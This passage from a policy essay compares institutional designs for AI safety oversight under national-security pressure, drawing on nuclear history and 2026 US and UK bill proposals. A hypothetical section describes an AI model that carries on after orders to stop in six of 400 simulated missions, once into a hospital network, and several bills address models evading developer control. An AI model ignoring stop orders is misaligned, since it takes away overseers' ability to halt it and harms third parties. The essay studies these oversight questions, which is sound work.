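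But exposing operators to danger isn't enough to make reactors safe. In 1961 a small US Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators after one of them pulled a control rod too far by hand. The design allowed a single rod to cause the explosion. Soviet submariners also lived beside their reactors. Eight of them died within weeks of a reactor accident on the submarine K-19 in 1961, and ten people died when a submarine reactor exploded during refuelling in 1985. The people at risk in these cases had little power over the design or the schedule, whereas Rickover had that power and used it to refuse work he didn't trust.

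### How far the cases can be trusted

The cases suggest that governments in a hurry for security reasons often build first and arrange outside safety checks later, usually after a scandal. Displacement is only part of this pattern, because the checks can then last for decades, though they remain vulnerable when governments are in a hurry again.

The famous cases make the pattern look more certain than it is. Historians write about Hanford because it went badly. Secret programmes that avoided accidents would leave few traces, as would those that hid them. The Navy is on the list because it did well, so one success among several failures doesn't show how common success is.

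The cases aren't independent. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the weapons plants, licensed the civilian reactors and helped to start the Navy's programme, so three of the five cases trace back to the same agency. The recent damage to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the weapons-plant board and the testing office all occurred under one president, whose administration has also cut safety rules that have nothing to do with security.

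A fair test would compare these programmes with ordinary industries. Asbestos manufacturers hid evidence for decades that their product was killing people, and they had no national security reason to do so. If commercial pressure alone can do that much harm, some of what went wrong at the AEC might have happened without the Cold War. Hanford's deliberate release of 1949 is harder to explain that way, because the Air Force wanted it to learn about the Soviet Union.

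## Which institutional designs keep safety separate from national advantage

A legislature can make it harder for officials to suppress an awkward finding, as the Atomic Energy Commission tried to do with the results of its cooling tests. It can set a safety office's purpose, funding and publication duties, and decide who may dismiss its head and whether the office can stop anything. Officials have found ways around most such rules, and nearly all of the rules reduce speed or secrecy.

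### Purpose, people and money

A statute can give an office a single job, preventing unintended harm. A director who dropped the tests for malfunction would then be breaking the law. By contrast, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would write CAISI into law with 27 duties. The first of its stated purposes is continued American leadership in AI. A few of the duties concern reliability, but a director short of staff could neglect those while carrying out the rest.

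The draft also allows national advantage to count in the safety test. It treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It doesn't specify whose benefits, so an official could include a military lead.

Governments can bypass an office with a narrow mandate by sending the important models to another body, as President Trump did in June when he gave the NSA the main role in cyber testing. A narrow mandate doesn't require giving up any secrecy, but an office with no duty to consider benefits may ask for delays that aren't worthwhile.

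Directors who can lose their jobs at any time have a reason to soften their reports. The usual protection is a fixed term, longer than one government's, with dismissal only for misconduct. Under the House draft, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the centre's director, with no fixed term. Congress could not add much protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress may not shield the single head of a powerful agency from dismissal by the president.

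A law can require notice and reasons before a director is removed, as it does for inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments. But in January 2025 Trump dismissed at least 17 of them without the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. A government can also leave a post empty, as it did with the board that oversees the weapons plants. Letting a career deputy take over with full powers would solve that problem. Strong protection also makes it hard to remove a bad director.

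The reporting line matters because whoever reads a finding first can often decide who else reads it. Reporting to someone outside the ministries that promote AI or want to use it prevents the Atomic Energy Commission's mistake. Ministers can get around the formal reporting line by asking for informal briefings, as the White House reportedly did with CAISI. The House draft would keep the centre in the Commerce Department, but would let its director send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the White House science office, and would include the director in any White House process on AI policy. This is a partial remedy, because it would get a finding past an unwilling Commerce Secretary, but only to people who work for the same president.

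A reporting line to Congress would be safer. The draft requires an annual report to two congressional committees, which must cover international competition and new abilities that matter for security but need not cover malfunction. An office that reports independently can also be left out of meetings, since officials may prefer not to discuss their plans in front of someone who reports elsewhere.

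Cutting the budget is the easiest way to weaken an office without changing its legal duties. The draft authorises $100 million a year for three years, and would let the centre keep fees from auditors and large developers without asking Congress each year. The $100 million is only a ceiling, because Congress has to appropriate the money separately and could provide far less. Fees are harder to cut, but they give legislators less control over a wasteful office, and if an office depends on fees from five companies, its staff may come to see them as customers.

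The whole section on the centre would expire three years after becoming law. In the third year, a director with an alarming report to publish about an American model would also be asking politicians to renew the job.

### Publication and incident reports

A legal duty to publish guards against the kind of pause that officials imposed on CAISI in June 2026. The law can set a date for a public report with a classified annex, so that officials can keep the details of a problem secret but must disclose that it exists. Officials can still weaken this requirement by moving everything important into the annex or by reporting only averages in the public part.

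The House draft makes the second of these easy. The centre would publish only aggregate audit findings, with any redactions its director thought necessary. Information that a company gave the centre for its work could not become public without the company's consent, and no government could use it to regulate the company activity it concerned. The drafters presumably wanted companies to be frank. But if the makers of the flaw-finding model lend it to the centre and the centre finds that it strays, a lawyer could argue that this rule covers the finding.

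The draft has a better rule for companies' own reports. A developer may black out parts of a safety report to protect trade secrets or national security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed, justify the removal and keep the original for five years. Congress could apply the same rule to the government, so that someone could later check whether the secrecy had been necessary. This would take some staff time and occasionally reveal a detail that helps an attacker.

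Incident reporting deals with harm that tests have missed. Under the draft, a developer would have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which means theft of or tampering with a model's weights, failure of its safeguards, or loss of control. If lives were at imminent risk, it would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of delay. Such a rule would have made it costly for OpenAI to keep quiet about a breach like that of the Australian Medicare portal.

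Companies could still evade the reporting duty, since they decide when they have "discovered" an incident, and the draft does not define loss of control. The duty also falls on developers, not agencies, so a Pentagon unit that saw its own copy of a model misbehave would not have to tell the centre.

American aviation has a good way to reduce the reluctance to report. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power over their licences. If they do so within ten days and the mistake was unintentional, they usually escape a penalty from the regulator. NASA removes the names and publishes information that others can learn from. Some careless pilots go unpunished as a result, but other crews learn about hazards such as a confusing runway. The House draft would keep incident reports confidential but has no clear provision for publishing anonymised lessons from them.

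### Delay, audit and exemption

An office that cannot delay a release cannot keep a model off the market, even if it finds a serious fault. Proposals differ on who has to act first. Under a bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the model's evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the bill does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

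A law could require the regulator to get a court order before stopping a release, or it could let the regulator stop the release and the company appeal. If the court takes three weeks, the first design leaves a possibly dangerous model in public use for that time. Companies can fairly object that a government able to stop a model on its own authority can also use the power to punish a critic, as Anthropic has recently experienced. A short emergency order that lapses unless a judge extends it would address most of both concerns.

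Neither version helps if the law applies only to a "release", because a company could use the model internally or give it to a defence ministry without putting it on the market.

Outside auditors guard against an office that makes mistakes or hides them, but developers can get round this check by hiring lenient auditors. Anthropic's bill would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Under the House draft, the centre would license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and discipline those who broke them. The auditors hired under the White House accord face no such rules. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't take money from the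 developers they would assess. The Pentagon does fund them, however, so they would be better placed to contradict a company than the military. Any outside audit takes extra time, and using auditors with security clearances means more people know the secret.

The last choice, how to write the exemptions for national security, determines how effective the others are. The House draft defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes that include a model evading control. It excludes any risk "from lawful activity of the Federal Government". Most of the draft's protections depend on that definition, so they would not cover the federal government's own lawful use of AI.

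American law already contains a narrower exemption. The defense secretary may stop an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, but the inspector general then has 30 days to tell Congress. Officials can avoid this reporting requirement by discouraging an investigation before it starts, and the requirement works only if someone in Congress cares. Still, it reveals very little secret information, because the congressional committees learn that the secretary used the power but need not learn every detail of what the investigators found.

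### What the proposals would do

The Federation of American Scientists wants to fix the June executive order rather than replace it. Under that order, the NSA director both sets the threshold for a "covered" model and decides which models cross it, which the Federation calls "a concentration of authority with no outside validation". The Federation would have the Pentagon bring in research centres as assessors and have NIST publish the qualifications for "trusted partners", the companies that get early access. Agencies with clearances would still make the final decision. The plan might reveal flaws in a benchmark's design, but it would not reveal whether a model strays from its task, because the benchmark would still measure only cyber ability.

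The Great American AI Act has been split into separate bills since June. LawAI describes the Act as the product of months of negotiation and reports that news of Mythos's cyber abilities moved Trahan to support it, which supports the view that safety measures get their political force from security concerns. Later in June, a House committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to put the testing centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that the rules for frontier models moved into a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to two committees on 23 July, but no later action.

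The FRONTIER Act also has a weakness that the June draft lacked. According to PolicyRisk, the act would cover a company as a "large" developer if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A Commerce official could raise these thresholds by rule, so an administration could reduce the number of companies covered without asking Congress.

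Politico published Anthropic's bill on 16 October. Its main limit, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), is that the government could block a model only if the risk was imminent, came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, and was on the same scale as in the House draft. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. In June the company had sounded firmer, asking Congress for mandatory independent tests and for legal authority to block or delay dangerous models (Quartz, 2026).

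Hashim credits the October bill for its rules on company security and on models that escape containment. But the bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators, and it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Blocking state action removes a useful backup, because state governments have no army to equip and less reason to care about the lead over China. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic told critics it would revise the wording on state laws.

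Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill from Sanders's office, describes a new cabinet-level agency that would protect the public from the dangers of AI, advised by a board of outside experts. Development of advanced AI would pause until the agency had rules and a way to review models. People who broke the bans could face up to 20 years in prison. This agency would have the clearest safety mandate of the five, and it would not belong to any ministry that sells or uses AI. However, the president can dismiss cabinet members. A president who wanted to race could appoint a secretary who agreed, and no other agency would be responsible for safety.

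In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's science secretary, said that a law would make companies' testing agreements binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. The government has drafted very little and has yet to introduce a bill, and Andy Burnham wants an international agreement first. AISI's good record since its renaming therefore depends on choices that ministers could reverse without a vote.

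In the table, a dash means that the proposal's text, its official summary or press accounts of it mention no such rule.

| | Federation of American Scientists | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic's bill | Sanders–Casar bill | Kyle's plan for AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-only mandate | No; cyber ability only | No; American leadership is listed first | — | Mostly; protecting the public from AI | — |
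| Appointment and dismissal | — | Commerce Secretary appoints; no fixed term | — | — | — |
| Reporting line outside promoters and military | No; NSA decides | No; Commerce, with direct access to the National Security Council | No; Commerce | Yes; its own agency | Partly; at arm's length from ministers |
| Protected funding | — | Up to $100 million a year for three years, plus fees | — | — | — |
| Duty to publish | Criteria for early access | Aggregate audit findings, with redactions | — | — | — |
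| Incident reporting | — | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | — | — |
| Power to delay | — | Centre refers cases to the Attorney General | Only by court order | Pause until rules exist; ban on superintelligence | — |
| Outside auditors | Federally funded research centres | Licensed by the centre | Self-certified; developers may pay | Expert advisory board | — |
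| Security exemptions | Benchmark stays classified | Lawful federal activity exempt | — | — | — |

The House draft is the most detailed, and much of its detail on companies is good, but it is weak on the government that would enforce it. The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, provides for a strong agency but has hardly any published rules for holding that agency accountable.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more recent bills under discussion in Congress in early December: a draft SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act that Obernolte has not joined. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model's release. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions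 that harm third parties, and allow CAISI to limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of SAFE, apart from its emergency powers to halt a model, would take effect only after 18 months.

But all three would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI. The power to delay a release grew much stronger between June and December, while the reporting line hardly changed.

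None of the American bills is close to becoming law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were also considering a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

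### Separate from the security agencies or inside them

Even if Congress wanted a strong safety office, it would have to decide where to put it, and people who care equally about safety disagree on this.

Those who want safety testing kept outside the security agencies worry mainly about conflicts of interest. An agency that would rather not find defects in a model also controls the testers' careers and can classify their findings. The Federation's complaint about the NSA is a mild version of this concern, since the Federation would accept an outside check on the agency's work. A separate office can also talk to hospitals, universities and foreign testers, who may be reluctant to share information with an intelligence agency.

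Some people would put the office inside because only people with clearances can see how a model behaves in military use. The flaw-finding model may behave well on a civilian test but badly on a real military network, where the software is unusual and orders change partway through. Insiders also hear about a purchase before the contract is signed, when the design is still easy to change, and a commander may listen to a colleague who has been on operations. CAISI illustrates the risk of keeping the office outside, because it was separate from the security agencies and seems to have been peripheral to the decisions on Mythos and Fable.

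British military aviation is a decent example of why a safety regulator might belong inside a defence ministry. In 2006 a Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. A review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the formal study of the aircraft's hazards had been careless and missed the danger. The Ministry of Defence then created an aviation safety regulator within the ministry, but outside the commands that fly the aircraft and the teams that buy them. A civilian body would have struggled to get the same access to combat aircraft.

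The two camps are partly worried about different failures. The people in charge of the Nimrod did not know about the fault, whereas officials at the Atomic Energy Commission knew about the cooling tests and carried on. Access remedies ignorance, but it does little to stop officials from concealing problems they already know about. AI testing is likely to produce both problems. Ignorance seems more likely at first, while methods are poor, and concealment more likely later, when armed forces depend on particular models and a bad result has serious consequences.

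Whether a safety office sits inside a security agency may also matter less than either side thinks. The Navy's reactor programme judged its own safety but could refuse a design, while the separate board for the nuclear weapons plants could only advise. An embedded office that can refuse a design is probably better for safety than a separate one that can't. But a security agency will seldom grant that power, so Congress or Parliament would have to require it.

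SAFE's evaluators would face the same dispute inside companies. They would see a model before the developer's staff began to rely on it, which no outside auditor can guarantee. But after two years of working alongside that staff, they might find it awkward to ask for a halt.

### Following one finding

In a hypothetical case, a defence ministry wants to use the flaw-finding model against enemy networks. In a classified test of 400 simulated missions, the model outperforms every rival, but in six missions it continues after being ordered to stop, once into a hospital's network.

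Six in 400 is 1.5%. If the ministry runs 50 real missions and the rate holds, the chance of at least one such failure is

$$1 - 0.985^{50} \approx 0.53.$$

Someone could truthfully write in a summary that the model obeys orders to stop 98.5% of the time, and readers would not guess that an incident within the year was more likely than not.

**A unit inside the security agency** learns of the problem first and understands it best. Its testers know which real networks resemble the simulated one and can warn the commander the same afternoon. They can also suggest a fix, perhaps a separate program that disconnects the model when an officer orders it to stop.

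The unit's head could bury the finding by writing "98.5% compliant" in the summary. An agency chief one level up, who has already told ministers that the model is ready, could also bury it. Or the finding could stay where it is, and the developer and the bank that uses a civilian version with the same fault may never hear of it. All of this can happen without anyone lying, if each official decides that the next one doesn't need the detail.

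**A separate civilian regulator** has better reasons to act on the fault but is less likely to learn of it. Because the test used secret missions on a secret network, the agency buries the result by not sharing it. The regulator may find the fault in its own tests, but civilian tasks contain fewer sudden orders to stop, so it might see one failure in 400 and attribute it to chance.

If it does find the fault, it can tell the developer, warn the bank and delay the civilian release, but it can't do much about the military version if the law exempts lawful government activity. The ministry might even welcome a delay to the civilian release, since it would have the model to itself.

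**A hybrid** would have one test and two reporting lines. Security-cleared staff from the regulator would sit with the agency's testers and leave with their own copy of the logs. The agency's testers would report to the commander, and the regulator's staff would report to their own director, who would have to tell the developer and the relevant legislative committees the findings within a fixed time. The director would also publish a sentence or two that reveals nothing about the missions, such as "This model sometimes continues after an order to stop, so users should be able to disconnect it."

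Some invented numbers show why the second line helps. Suppose a finding inside the agency must pass four officials before it reaches anyone who could halt the purchase, and each passes it on intact 80% of the time. It gets through with probability $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$. The regulator's line has two such officials, so its chance is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. If the two lines fail independently, at least one succeeds with probability

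$$1 - (1-0.41)(1-0.64) \approx 0.79.$$

They won't be fully independent, because a president or prime minister who wants the model can pressure both. In the worst case, the second line adds nothing beyond its own 64%.

The agency can also obstruct the regulator in less visible ways. It can run a revealing test on a day when the regulator's staff are absent, so the law should require a log of every test, including abandoned ones. It can withdraw the clearance of an inspector it finds awkward, so inspectors should be able to appeal to someone outside the agency. It can also press for joint wording that softens "carried on after an order to stop" to "showed some latency in task termination". The simplest protection is to let the two bodies report separately, even when they agree.

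The public sentence is probably the part most vulnerable to delay. If the agency has to approve it, publication may take months. If it is instead published after 14 days unless a named official objects in writing, and the objection goes to the committees, the agency can't delay it by not responding.

This arrangement needs two sets of cleared staff and perhaps a few extra weeks. A few dozen more people would also know that the ministry had the model. In an emergency, the commander could still use the model before anyone had fixed it, but would have to accept the risk in writing, and people outside the ministry would know about the six missions.
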